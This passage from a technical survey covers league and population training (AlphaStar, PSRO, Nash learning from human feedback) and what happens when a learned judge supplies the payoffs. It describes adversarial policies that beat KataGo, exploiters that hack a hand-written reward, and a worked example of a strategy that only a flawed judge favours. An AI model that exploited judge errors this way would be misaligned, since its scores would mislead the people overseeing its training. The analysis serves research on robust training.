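The league depended on human games for much of its variety. Without any human data, the simplified version reached an Elo of only 149. Training started the agents from a policy that imitated human play and penalized them for straying from it. The main agents sometimes also earned extra reward for following a build order (the opening sequence of buildings and units) from a human game.

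AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the game's official server. They played from anonymous accounts, which prevented opponents from studying them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable the agents would be if opponents played them repeatedly.

### Exploiters that fall behind

Copying AlphaStar's league with less computing power did not work well. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a version at Tencent that generated data 1/73 as fast as AlphaStar and learned from it 1/30 as fast. It had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing the Zerg race on one map. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole produced few kinds of unit.

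The resets caused much of the problem. Giving exploiters as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per period, making the population grow too slowly. With shorter periods, the exploiters restarted from a weak imitation policy and could not catch up with the main agent, which kept learning throughout. The choice of race may also have contributed. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's own games between two Zerg players and found that it relied on the same four units throughout.

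They tried several new kinds of exploiter. Some started from policies fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from a stored exploiter instead of returning to the imitation policy. Always continuing from the strongest exploiter risked filling the league with similar opponents, so they chose one that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, and the main agents trained with them became stronger and more robust. The full system also used a few hand-written rules and limited how fast policies changed. After 47 to 57 days of training, it won 35 of 36 games against four invited players of Master or Grandmaster rank.

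Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar also lost their effect as training went on. A free search through all possible strategies rarely found a weakness in a strong main agent. They therefore kept some exploiters of the old kind and added others, each rewarded until its next reset for following a build order from a human game. Some of the added exploiters started from the main agent's latest parameters and received the build orders it won with most often, to refine the details. Others started from the imitation policy and received build orders that the main agent carried out poorly and had presumably explored little.

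Huang and colleagues trained this league and the AlphaStar copy for ten days with equal resources, then tested both main agents against every player in the two leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70.2 per cent of its games on average but only 1 per cent against its toughest opponent. The new agent won 84.1 per cent on average and 44 per cent against its toughest opponent. The new agent could also predict its opponent's strategy, so the exploiters do not account for the whole difference. In five-day tests, though, exploiters with goals chosen in this way helped more than those with random goals.

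Repeated games against people were harder for the new agent. After 50 days of training, it played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were free to search for weaknesses. It led each of them early on, but its win rate fell as they learned, and it finished with two 10–10 draws and a 12–8 win.

### Attacks on Go programs

The strongest Go programs learn mainly by self-play, without exploiters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of one such program, KataGo. They could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. The exploiter won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The exploiter gets KataGo to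 form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo responds to the threat too late.

KataGo beats human professionals but loses to an adversary that most amateurs can easily beat. The spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues would suggest that such cycles are rare among players as strong as KataGo. Human experts also learned the adversary's method and used it to defeat several superhuman programs.

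Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, already adopted by KataGo's developers, was to start a small fraction of self-play games from positions that contained the ring attack. The resulting network defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even when that network used 65,536 search steps per move. A different adversary used an unrelated trick to beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games, though that network used only 512 steps. Another defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but an adversary still won 78 per cent of games against the transformer at 65,536 steps.

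The remaining repair resembled a small league. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved program. With enough search, the final program reliably beat the first eight adversaries, but the ninth still won 42 per cent of games when the program used 65,536 search steps. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but 4 per cent at 4,096.

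Within the nine rounds, each adversary continued from the one before, and all of them used some form of the ring attack. The separate adversary started from a much earlier checkpoint, as a reset exploiter might, and found another variant the program could not handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation but that the defence does not generalise well. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many they could train against. They suggest PSRO as a remedy but did not test it, so the Go results are evidence against self-play and a single line of adversaries more than against a full league.

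### A racing league

Leagues can also help when there are more than two players. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race in groups of four. They drew the learner's opponents from its own history with probability 75 per cent. If its $K$ checkpoints are numbered from oldest to newest, the probability of choosing checkpoint $k$ from this history is

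$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}.$$

Training ended with about 55 checkpoints, and the newest was about 37 times as likely as the oldest to appear as an opponent. The remaining opponents came from 20 fixed policies, of which four had learned to fly fast without seeing other drones and sixteen came from groups of four that had learned together. The training used no exploiters and added no policies to the fixed pool.

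The groups that had learned together show why it helps to train with outside partners. Their members avoided one another almost perfectly, but when a policy from one of these groups raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average. Policies from the league and from fictitious self-play completed about 90 per cent in the same four-drone test. With more drones, the league policies did better than those from fictitious self-play, but their completion rate fell to 56 per cent with eight drones.

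Across 64,000 simulated races against mixed opponents, league-trained drones also had the highest completion rate. Their average lap took 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds longer than that of drones trained alone. The mixed opponents included the same kinds of policy as the league's fixed pool, which gave league-trained drones an advantage over those trained by fictitious self-play. In four real races, each with three league-trained drones against a five-time Swiss champion, the drones completed 92 per cent of the course on average and the champion 58 per cent.

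### The game engine decides who won

In all of these systems, a fixed program determines the result. AlphaStar's agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The racing simulator computed its reward from progress, rank, rotation, distance to other drones and collisions. Its designers had to set the penalty for close flying, and a higher penalty made the drones safer and slower. However, the formula scored unfamiliar manoeuvres by the same rule as familiar ones.

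A game's rules can reward play that people would not regard as good. Wang and colleagues also trained an adversary that tricked KataGo, when it played without search, into passing too early. The adversary then passed too and won because its few stones scattered through KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. Human players would normally remove such stones as dead before scoring, but the win was valid under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, so the mistake was KataGo's.

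Additional rewards can be less reliable than the final result of a game. When Huang and colleagues rewarded exploiters for resembling a target build order, the agents tended to produce its common military units and skip the critical ones. The researchers then rewarded correct steps only up to the first mistake. The exploiters had hacked a hand-written reward formula, but the game engine still decided who won each match. If an exploiter won 70 per cent of its games against the main agents, the main agents had a real weakness, which they could learn to correct by practising against a frozen copy of the exploiter. A high score from a learned judge could instead mean that the exploiter had found a weakness in the judge.

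## Which guarantees survive when a judge supplies the payoff

The argument for using population methods on language models has five premises:

1. Training fails because the opponents keep changing.
2. Training against a mixture of opponents prevents that failure.
3. The payoffs are correct, apart from sampling noise.
4. The game is zero-sum.
5. Matches are cheap enough to fill a payoff table.

A learned judge makes systematic errors in the payoffs, and these also affect how far the other premises hold.

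### Changing opponents and mixtures

Changing opponents are only part of the problem for language models. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in a single policy with no opponent. PSRO freezes the opponents while each new policy trains, but the new policy's own text still moves away from the transcripts that people labelled.

A mixture of opponents does stop a learner from adapting to the habits of one partner. Whether it also dilutes the judge's errors depends on what causes them. Let $U_{ij}$ be the true payoff of policy $i$ against policy $j$, and write the judged payoff as

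$$\hat U_{ij} = U_{ij} + a_i + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ is an error about policy $i$ that recurs against every opponent, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is an error specific to one pairing. If the pairing errors are independent and average zero, training against 25 equally likely opponents makes their combined effect about a fifth as large but leaves $a_i$ unchanged. For example, if a negotiator ends every conversation with a confident account of how well it did, and the judge overrates such endings, the negotiator gains the same bonus against every opponent in the mixture.

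### Zero-sum scoring and the cost of matches

The format of the judge's verdict can make a game zero-sum. If the judge must name a winner or divide one point between two debaters, their scores always add up to one, and subtracting half a point from each makes the total zero. The zero-sum guarantees then apply, but only to the judge's scores.

The total payoff in the underlying task may vary. In the haggling example, the buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus add up to 1 if they reach a deal and to 0 if they don't. A judge that always divides one point between them awards one point too many when there is no deal, so at least one side's score is too high by half a point or more. Grading each side separately avoids this problem but loses the guarantees that depend on a zero-sum game.

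The number of matches required is easier to deal with. If each conversation ends in a win or a loss, worth 1 or −1, estimating the average payoff for one pair of policies with a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 conversations. Covering every pair in a population of a hundred policies then takes about 2 million conversations, all of which the judge has to score.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduced this cost for PSRO in simulated contests between network attackers and defenders. They simulated the payoffs that the equilibrium depends on and used a model trained on earlier results to predict the rest. Suppose the two players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ strategies, and the equilibrium uses $s_1$ and $s_2$ of them. The payoffs that matter are those of every strategy against the ones the other side actually uses, and they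 number

$$n_1 s_2 + n_2 s_1 - s_1 s_2.$$

In a 21 by 21 table, this comes to 80 of the 441 entries if each side uses two strategies and 360 if each uses twelve. Lanier and colleagues tested both cases with a budget of 5 per cent of the table at each iteration. With two strategies a side, either player could gain at most 0.024 of the payoff range by deviating, compared with 0.036 when they simulated every entry, a difference that was not statistically significant. With twelve, the maximum gain was 0.082 under the budget and 0.045 when they simulated every entry.

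The same approach could save conversations and calls to a judge, but it would not correct the judge's errors.

### How much error an equilibrium tolerates

Some judge error is harmless. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the true payoffs, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ the judged ones, and let $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium of the judged game. Suppose the judge errs by at most $e$ on this pair, on every policy $\pi'$ played against $\mu^*$, and on every policy $\mu'$ played against $\pi^*$. Then for any $\pi'$,

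$$R_1(\pi',\mu^*) \;\le\; \hat R_1(\pi',\mu^*) + e \;\le\; \hat R_1(\pi^*,\mu^*) + e \;\le\; R_1(\pi^*,\mu^*) + 2e.$$

The middle step holds because $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$ under the judge's payoff, and the other two follow from the bound on the judge's error. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Neither player can therefore gain more than $2e$ in true payoff by changing its own policy, so the pair is a $2e$-equilibrium of the true game.

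The proof also holds for games that are not zero-sum. Exploitability, the sum of the two players' possible gains, is at most $4e$ in general and at most $2e$ if the true and judged games are both zero-sum, because the error on the equilibrium pair then cancels. If training stops when a player could still gain $\gamma$ by the judge's scores, the limit on that player's true gain becomes $2e + \gamma$, as *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows for the uniform version of the bound.

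In that version, which Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved for estimated payoffs, $e$ is the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues showed that errors elsewhere don't matter. A judge can be useless on a pairing that involves neither side's equilibrium strategy without giving either player any reason to deviate. The direction of the errors also matters. With $\Delta = \hat R_1 - R_1$, player 1's true gain from switching to $\pi'$ is at most

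$$\Delta(\pi^*,\mu^*) - \Delta(\pi',\mu^*),$$

so the harm comes from overrating the equilibrium or underrating a departure from it. In 240 test runs, this version of the bound, with an allowance for imperfect equilibrium solving, averaged a quarter of the size of the uniform one.

Lanier and colleagues note that the bound applies whatever the origin of the errors, so it can be used for a learned judge, but a small $e$ is hard to establish for one. The condition covers every possible $\pi'$, including policies that nobody has trained yet, so checking the judge on the current population only limits the gains from switching to current members. An average error on held-out transcripts doesn't supply $e$ either, because training searches for policies with high judged scores and may reach an equilibrium made up of the play that the judge overrates most.

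### A strategy that only the judge favours

A small change to rock-paper-scissors shows what happens when $e$ is large. Add a strategy F that truly loses to each of the other three, for a payoff of −1, but that the judge scores as beating each of them by 0.2. The judge scores everything else correctly. Its payoff table, from the row player's side, is

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
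| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 (truly 1) |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 (truly 1) |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 (truly 1) |
| F | 0.2 (truly −1) | 0.2 (truly −1) | 0.2 (truly −1) | 0 |

When PSRO runs on the judged payoffs, starting from rock, the first two passes go as they did without F, but the third differs. The first two are unchanged because paper earns 1 against rock and scissors earns 1 against paper, while F earns only 0.2.

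| Pass | Mixture | Best response by the judge | Judged exploitability | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All rock | Paper | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | All paper | Scissors | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | One third each of rock, paper and scissors | F | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | All F | No reply gains | 0 | 2 |

By the third pass, the loop has found the true equilibrium, which is the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors. Each of those three earns zero against the mixture, while the judge scores F at 0.2, so F is the best response. In the fourth table, F beats the other three strategies and ties with itself, so both players switch to F and the loop stops. Exploitability is zero under the judge's payoffs, but under the true payoffs each player could gain 1 by switching to any of the other three strategies.

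Fictitious play fails on the same game. If both players start with rock and keep their current move when another is equally good, after 16 rounds each has played rock 7 times, paper 3 times and scissors 6 times. The best honest reply, rock, now earns 3/16 (about 0.19), less than F's 0.2. Both players throw F in round 17 and in every round after that.

Naive self-play never chooses F in this example because it trains only against the latest policy, and an honest counter to a pure strategy always earns 1. Averaging over past opponents removes those large gains, so a moderate judge error is enough to determine which reply looks best. The same tends to happen near any true equilibrium, where no honest change of strategy brings a gain.

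Adding more honest strategies doesn't help as long as the judge scores F above all of them. Suppose the judge scores honest strategy $k$ as losing to F by a margin $c_k > 0$. A mixture that plays each strategy $k$ with probability $\sigma_k$ then loses to F by $\sum_k \sigma_k c_k$ on average. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium mixture cannot lose on average to any strategy, so every $\sigma_k$ must be zero. Exploiters trained against F would fail too, since their reward comes from the same judge.

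The result changes if the judge scores even one honest strategy correctly against F. Suppose a version of rock exposes F's trick, so the judge gives that rock the correct payoff of 1. Against an even mixture of this rock, paper and scissors, F earns −1 in a third of games and 0.2 in the rest, an average of −0.2. The loop therefore stops at the even mixture and never adds F. Variety in the population helps if some member's play leads the judge to the right verdict.

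A KL penalty could also keep F out if F is far enough from the starting policy that the penalty exceeds the 0.2 that F appears to gain. The same penalty would suppress honest strategies equally far from that policy.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods that estimate games from simulation, calls a set of strategies a spurious equilibrium if it is an equilibrium of the estimated game but not of the true one. Playing more matches removes the spurious equilibria that sampling noise produces, but not the one at F.

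### Selection on judge error

Many small errors can have a similar effect, because picking the highest score favours candidates that the judge happens to overrate. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the judge's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The expected error of the top scorer is then

| Number of candidates | Expected error of the top scorer |
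|---|---|
| 12 | $1.6\,s$ |
| 100 | $2.5\,s$ |
| 1,000 | $3.2\,s$ |

These numbers are realistic for a league, since AlphaStar's had 12 learning agents and almost 900 stored players by the end. If $s$ is 5 percentage points of win rate, the top scorer among 1,000 equal candidates looks about 16 points better than it is.

Usually candidates also differ in true quality. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $q$, independently of the errors, then the share of the top scorer's apparent advantage that comes from judge error is

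$$\frac{s^2}{q^2 + s^2}.$$

When $q = s$, half of the advantage is real, and selection still finds better candidates. When $q$ is a third of $s$, 90 per cent of the advantage is error. This could become a problem late in training, when the remaining candidates are all strong and differ little in quality.

The errors may not be independent, because checkpoints of one policy share most of their behavior and the judge will tend to misjudge them in the same way. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the figures in the table shrink to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times their size, which is half for $\rho = 0.75$. The shared error remains, but comparing members of the population can't reveal it because it raises or lowers all their scores together.

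Training on the judge's scores breaks independence in a more harmful way. The candidates are no longer random draws, because reward hacking moves them towards the judge's errors. The errors for a policy trained this way can be much larger than those in the table, even when the population is small.

Using several judges would help most if their errors were unrelated. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models grade machine-written summaries and computed, for each grade, a range likely to contain the human score. The models tended to have wide ranges for the same documents. The average correlation between two judges' range widths was between 0.32 and 0.38 for fluency, consistency and relevance, but only 0.10 for coherence. These correlations measure whether judges are uncertain about the same documents, not whether they err in the same direction,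 but they suggest that averaging judges will cancel less error than it would if their errors were independent.

### Cyclic preferences in language-model judges

A judge that compares texts in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when LLMs judge models' answers to a standard set of instructions. They tested four trios of models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on between 4 and 8.5 per cent of instructions, and the rate was highest when all three models were close in strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21 and 23 per cent. One cause was position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers did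 not affect its verdicts.

The rate of cyclic verdicts varies widely between judges and tasks. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. When Gupta and Kumar had their four judges compare summaries for coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of trios were cyclic, compared with 25 per cent for random verdicts. The cycles were concentrated in certain documents. Between a third and a half of documents had at least one cycle, and two thirds did for one judge's verdicts on fluency. Each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 trios, so a single cycle is weak evidence against a judge.

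More recent results are more favourable. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school reading passages and student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Every judge had a strict cycle rate of 0.0 per cent on both sets of texts. Most inconsistencies were trios in which A tied with B and B with C, but A did not tie with C. This can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. The treatment of ties probably explains part of the difference from older results. None of the texts came from a model trained to score well with the judge, so the results do not show how often cycles would occur in population training.

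Each entry in a payoff table averages many conversations, which removes much of the inconsistency on single prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions and both orders, they found no cycles in the win rates among 20 models. A cycle that survives averaging is more harmful. Suppose A truly beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and A beats C by 0.4, but the judge scores C as beating A by 0.2. The equilibrium of the correct table puts all the weight on A. The judged table has the structure of rock-paper-scissors, so its equilibrium plays each policy a third of the time. A's true average payoff against that mixture is 0.2, so exploitability, summed over both players, is 0.4. A population method would also keep C as a counter to A and spend computation on training a reply to it.

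Counting cycles is nevertheless a poor test of whether a table is right. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical measure, the coefficient of consistency

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the number of cyclic trios and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible for that many items. They point out that it cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. F is an example. Rock, paper and scissors form one cycle out of a possible one, so $\zeta$ is 0. With F in the judged table, there is still one cycle, but the maximum for four strategies is two, and $\zeta$ rises to 0.5. The only cycle in the table is genuine, and every trio containing the misjudged strategy is consistent.

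Genuine cycles can also arise when a judge weighs several qualities. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by majority vote among three measures at a time, chosen from a list that included accuracy, running time and output length. It concluded that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency count together. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) instead filters out verdicts that form cycles, assuming that most are random errors. It acknowledges that answers with different strengths can produce real cycles, which the filter would treat as mistakes.

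A judge that gives each transcript a single score cannot rank three transcripts in a cycle, but it can still rank them wrongly. Its scores may also conflict with its own comparisons, an inconsistency that *TrustJudge* (2025) defines as a case where the higher-scoring answer doesn't win the direct comparison. The payoff table may then depend on whether the designers ask the judge for scores or comparisons.

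### Nash learning from human feedback

One line of work treats cyclic preferences as real and makes the equilibrium itself the aim of training. In Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge is a preference model $\mathcal P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. Two policies each write an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. The payoffs always add up to 1. The policy to be found is

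$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which wins at least half the time against any other policy, according to the preference model. Unlike the parties to a negotiation, the two policies don't interact, because each writes its answer without seeing the other's.

Munos and colleagues show how a population of people can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does. Suppose there are three equally common types of people and three answers. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is indifferent between the two answers in every other pair. Across the population, $y_2$ beats $y_1$, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each with probability two thirds. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If the first type becomes slightly less common, the equilibrium barely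 changes, but a Bradley–Terry reward model scores $y_1$ slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises that reward always gives $y_1$.

The cycle in this example contains information about people that a single score would lose. But if position bias had produced the same probabilities, the algorithm would find the same even mixture, and the table of preferences could not show whether the cycle reflected people's preferences or position bias.

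Storing a population of language models also takes a lot of memory, and Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid it. The opponent is a single policy that blends the current model with the starting one. In the version they analyse mathematically, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, so there is no need to sample from past policies as in fictitious play. On a summarisation task, training against blends with a modest weight on the starting model gave better results than pure self-play or training only against the starting model, although another language model judged that comparison. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) continues this approach for language models and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does so for diffusion models. Both allow for non-transitive preferences.

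A preference model may also go out of date less easily than a reward model. Munos and colleagues argue that the probability that people prefer one answer to another doesn't depend on which policies wrote them, whereas a reward model's scores depend on the mix of answers in its training data. They add that a learned preference model is fully independent of that mix only if it can represent the preferences perfectly and has unlimited data. With limited data, its estimates are still worst for the kinds of answers labellers rarely saw.

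Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, warn that solving for the equilibrium of a learned preference model typically leads to severe over-optimisation. For a fixed set of labels, they consider every preference function that fits the data reasonably well and choose the policy with the best worst-case result over all those functions and all opponents. In the example with F, this can work only if the data include comparisons between F and honest play. Without them, F loses to everything under one plausible preference function but beats the even mixture under another, so the method has no reason to prefer the honest equilibrium. The guarantee that Ye and colleagues prove therefore depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. This condition is close to unilateral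 coverage, and they doubt it can be met in practice for language models.

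## How much play a reward model's data must cover

In the rock-paper-scissors example, PSRO settled on strategy F because the judge gave the wrong scores to F's games against rock, paper and scissors. Labelled transcripts of those games would have corrected the error, but more labels for rock against paper would not have. Which pairings the data covers therefore matters more than how much data there is, and researchers have worked out which pairings are needed for simple reward models.

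### Varied co-players in the labels and in training

Developers can vary the co-players when they collect transcripts for people to label, when they train the policy, or both. Varying them in the labelled transcripts improves data coverage, meaning how well those transcripts represent the play the judge must score. Varying them in training enlarges the evaluation region, which is the set of transcripts the judge must score during training. People who recommend "broader coverage" often don't say which they mean.

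| Co-players in the labelled transcripts | Co-players in training | Data coverage | Evaluation region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Narrow | Narrow at first |
| One | Many | Narrow | Wide |
| Many | One | Wide | Narrow at first |
| Many | Many | Wide | Wide |

When the co-player never changes, the judge at first scores familiar play, as in the haggling example when the seller always asks 60 dollars. The judge's rankings stay correct only while both sides play in ways the labellers saw, and the buyer may over-adapt to this one seller.

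When a developer adds a league to an existing reward model, the policy trains against many co-players, but the reward model's labels come from play with only one. The unchanged reward model now has to score transcripts of sellers that ask 70 dollars, and it misranks them.

If labels are collected from many sellers but training uses only one, the judge can still work if that seller later raises its ask. However, fewer of the labels concern that seller.

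Varying the co-players in both the reward model's data and the policy's training helps to the extent that the two sets of co-players overlap. From labeled deals with sellers that ask for 50, 60 and 70 dollars, a reward model can learn to score a deal by its final price and ignore the asking price. It learns much less about how to score a deal with a seller that has learned to offer a free second product.

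### Measuring coverage

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) studies how to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of labelled comparisons. It assumes that each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the play, with unknown weights. In a negotiation, the features might be the seller's first ask and the final price.

Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the list of features of transcript $\tau$, and let $z_n = \phi(\tau_n) - \phi(\tau'_n)$ be the difference between the two transcripts in the $n$-th labelled pair. The data then enter through the matrix

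$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_n z_n z_n^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so it is convenient to measure the features of any new play from a fixed reference transcript. If $z_\pi$ is the average difference between the transcripts of a joint policy $\pi$ and that reference, a simplified form of the uncertainty about $\pi$ is

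$$U(\pi) = \sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} z_\pi}.$$

The uncertainty is small when the two members of the labelled pairs differ in the same ways as the new play differs from the reference. The error in the estimated reward is at most this uncertainty multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of features and the level of confidence required.

Suppose the features are the ask and the price, $\lambda$ is 1, and labellers have compared 10,000 pairs of transcripts from the old seller. In every pair, the seller asks for 60 dollars in both transcripts, and the buyer pays 45 dollars in one and 47 in the other. The reference is the purchase at 45 dollars.

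| New transcript | Added labels | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 60, price 47 | None | 0.01 |
| Ask 70, price 52 | None | 10 |
| Ask 70, price 52 | 1 comparison with the reference | 1 |
| Ask 70, price 52 | 100 comparisons with the reference | 0.1 |

Another million comparisons from the old seller would leave the second figure at 10, because none of them involves a change in the ask. A hundred comparisons with a change in the ask would reduce that figure by a factor of a hundred.

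The full measure also has a term for how the game moves from one state to the next, since Zhang and colleagues work offline and have to learn this from the same data. That term matters less for language models because developers can freely generate new conversations between two models, and only the labels are scarce.

### Three coverage conditions

Let $\pi^*$ be a Nash equilibrium and let $(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ be the joint policy in which only player $i$ switches to $\pi_i$. The three conditions differ in which joint policies must have low uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the number of pairings each condition involves when two players have 12 policies each and the equilibrium uses one policy per player.

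| Condition | What must be small | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | $U(\pi^*)$ | 1 |
| Unilateral coverage | $\max_{i,\,\pi_i} U(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | 23 |
| Uniform coverage | $\max_{\pi} U(\pi)$ | 144 |

Adding players widens the difference. With three players and a hundred policies each, unilateral coverage involves 298 combinations and uniform coverage a million.

Unilateral coverage requires data on more pairs of policies when the equilibrium is a mixture, because one player could switch to any policy while the other plays any policy in the mixture. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with F, the equilibrium mixes rock, paper and scissors, so unilateral coverage requires 15 of the 16 entries in the payoff table, and labellers could skip only F against itself.

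### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient by constructing two games that cannot be distinguished from the data. The following pair shows how such a proof works. Two debaters can each use style A or style B, and the labelled transcripts contain only A against A and B against B. Both pairings are even, so the payoff is zero in each. In one game, A truly beats B by 1, so both debaters use A at equilibrium, while in the other, B beats A by 1, so both use B.

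The data are identical in the two games and cover the equilibrium of each. Suppose a method produces strategies in which the debaters use A with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The exploitability of these strategies is $2 - p - q$ in the first game and $p + q$ in the second. These add up to 2, so exploitability is 1 or more in at least one of the games, even with unlimited labels.

If each checkpoint of a debating model argues only with copies of itself during self-play, the labelled transcripts contain no matches between different checkpoints. A judge trained on these transcripts may learn what a good debate looks like without learning which of two checkpoints would win.

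### Why unilateral coverage suffices

Checking that a pair of policies is an equilibrium requires the payoffs of that pair and of every case where one player deviates from it. Unilateral coverage makes the estimates of those payoffs accurate. A method that isn't given the equilibrium in advance must also avoid choosing another pair whose payoffs are poorly estimated.

The solution is to attach an error bar to every estimate. Let $\hat R_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s estimated payoff, and suppose it is within $b(\pi)$ of the true one. A cautious estimate of the exploitability of $\pi$ takes the highest plausible payoff for every departure and the lowest plausible payoff for staying:

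$$\bar\delta(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} \big(\hat R_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) + b(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\big) - \big(\hat R_i(\pi) - b(\pi)\big) \Big].$$

This is never lower than the true exploitability $\delta(\pi)$. The method then chooses the joint policy $\tilde\pi$ for which the cautious estimate is lowest. If there are $n$ players and $b^*$ is the largest error bar at the equilibrium and its one-player departures, then

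$$\delta(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \bar\delta(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \bar\delta(\pi^*) \;\le\; 4 n b^*.$$

The middle step holds because the method chose $\tilde\pi$ when $\pi^*$ was also available. The last step holds because no player truly gains by leaving $\pi^*$, so the estimated exploitability of $\pi^*$ is all error. Joint policies far from the equilibrium can have error bars of any size without affecting the result.

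The earlier $2e$ bound requires the judge to be accurate around the equilibrium that training finds using the judge's scores, which could be anywhere. Here the judge only has to be accurate around a true equilibrium, provided the method takes the error bars into account.

A game with three strategies shows what can happen otherwise. Strategy S ties with everything and the labels cover all of its matches, so it is an equilibrium with unilateral coverage. Strategy H truly beats strategy G by 1, but no labels cover that match and the judge scores it as a tie. Every payoff is then zero by the judge's scores, so two players who both use G also appear to be in equilibrium. Their true exploitability is 2, since each could gain 1 by switching to H. If the error bar on the unlabelled match is 1, the cautious estimate of exploitability is 2 for G and zero for S, so the method chooses S. PSRO and league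 training use only the scores and could stop at either strategy.

Error bars are much harder to obtain for language models. Ye and colleagues note that the uncertainty has no closed-form expression when the judge is a general neural network, so developers typically rely on heuristics.

### Opponents that the data cover poorly

For language models that write competing answers, Ye and colleagues express the same requirement as a coverage coefficient. It is the largest possible ratio between a judge's squared average error on the equilibrium policy against some opponent and its average squared error on the labelled data. If $C$ is the coefficient for the worst-covered opponent and $n$ is now the number of labels, their cautious method falls short of the equilibrium by at most

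$$4\beta\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $\beta$ depends on how many preference functions the judge could represent and on the confidence required. A coefficient a hundred times larger therefore takes a hundred times as many labels to offset.

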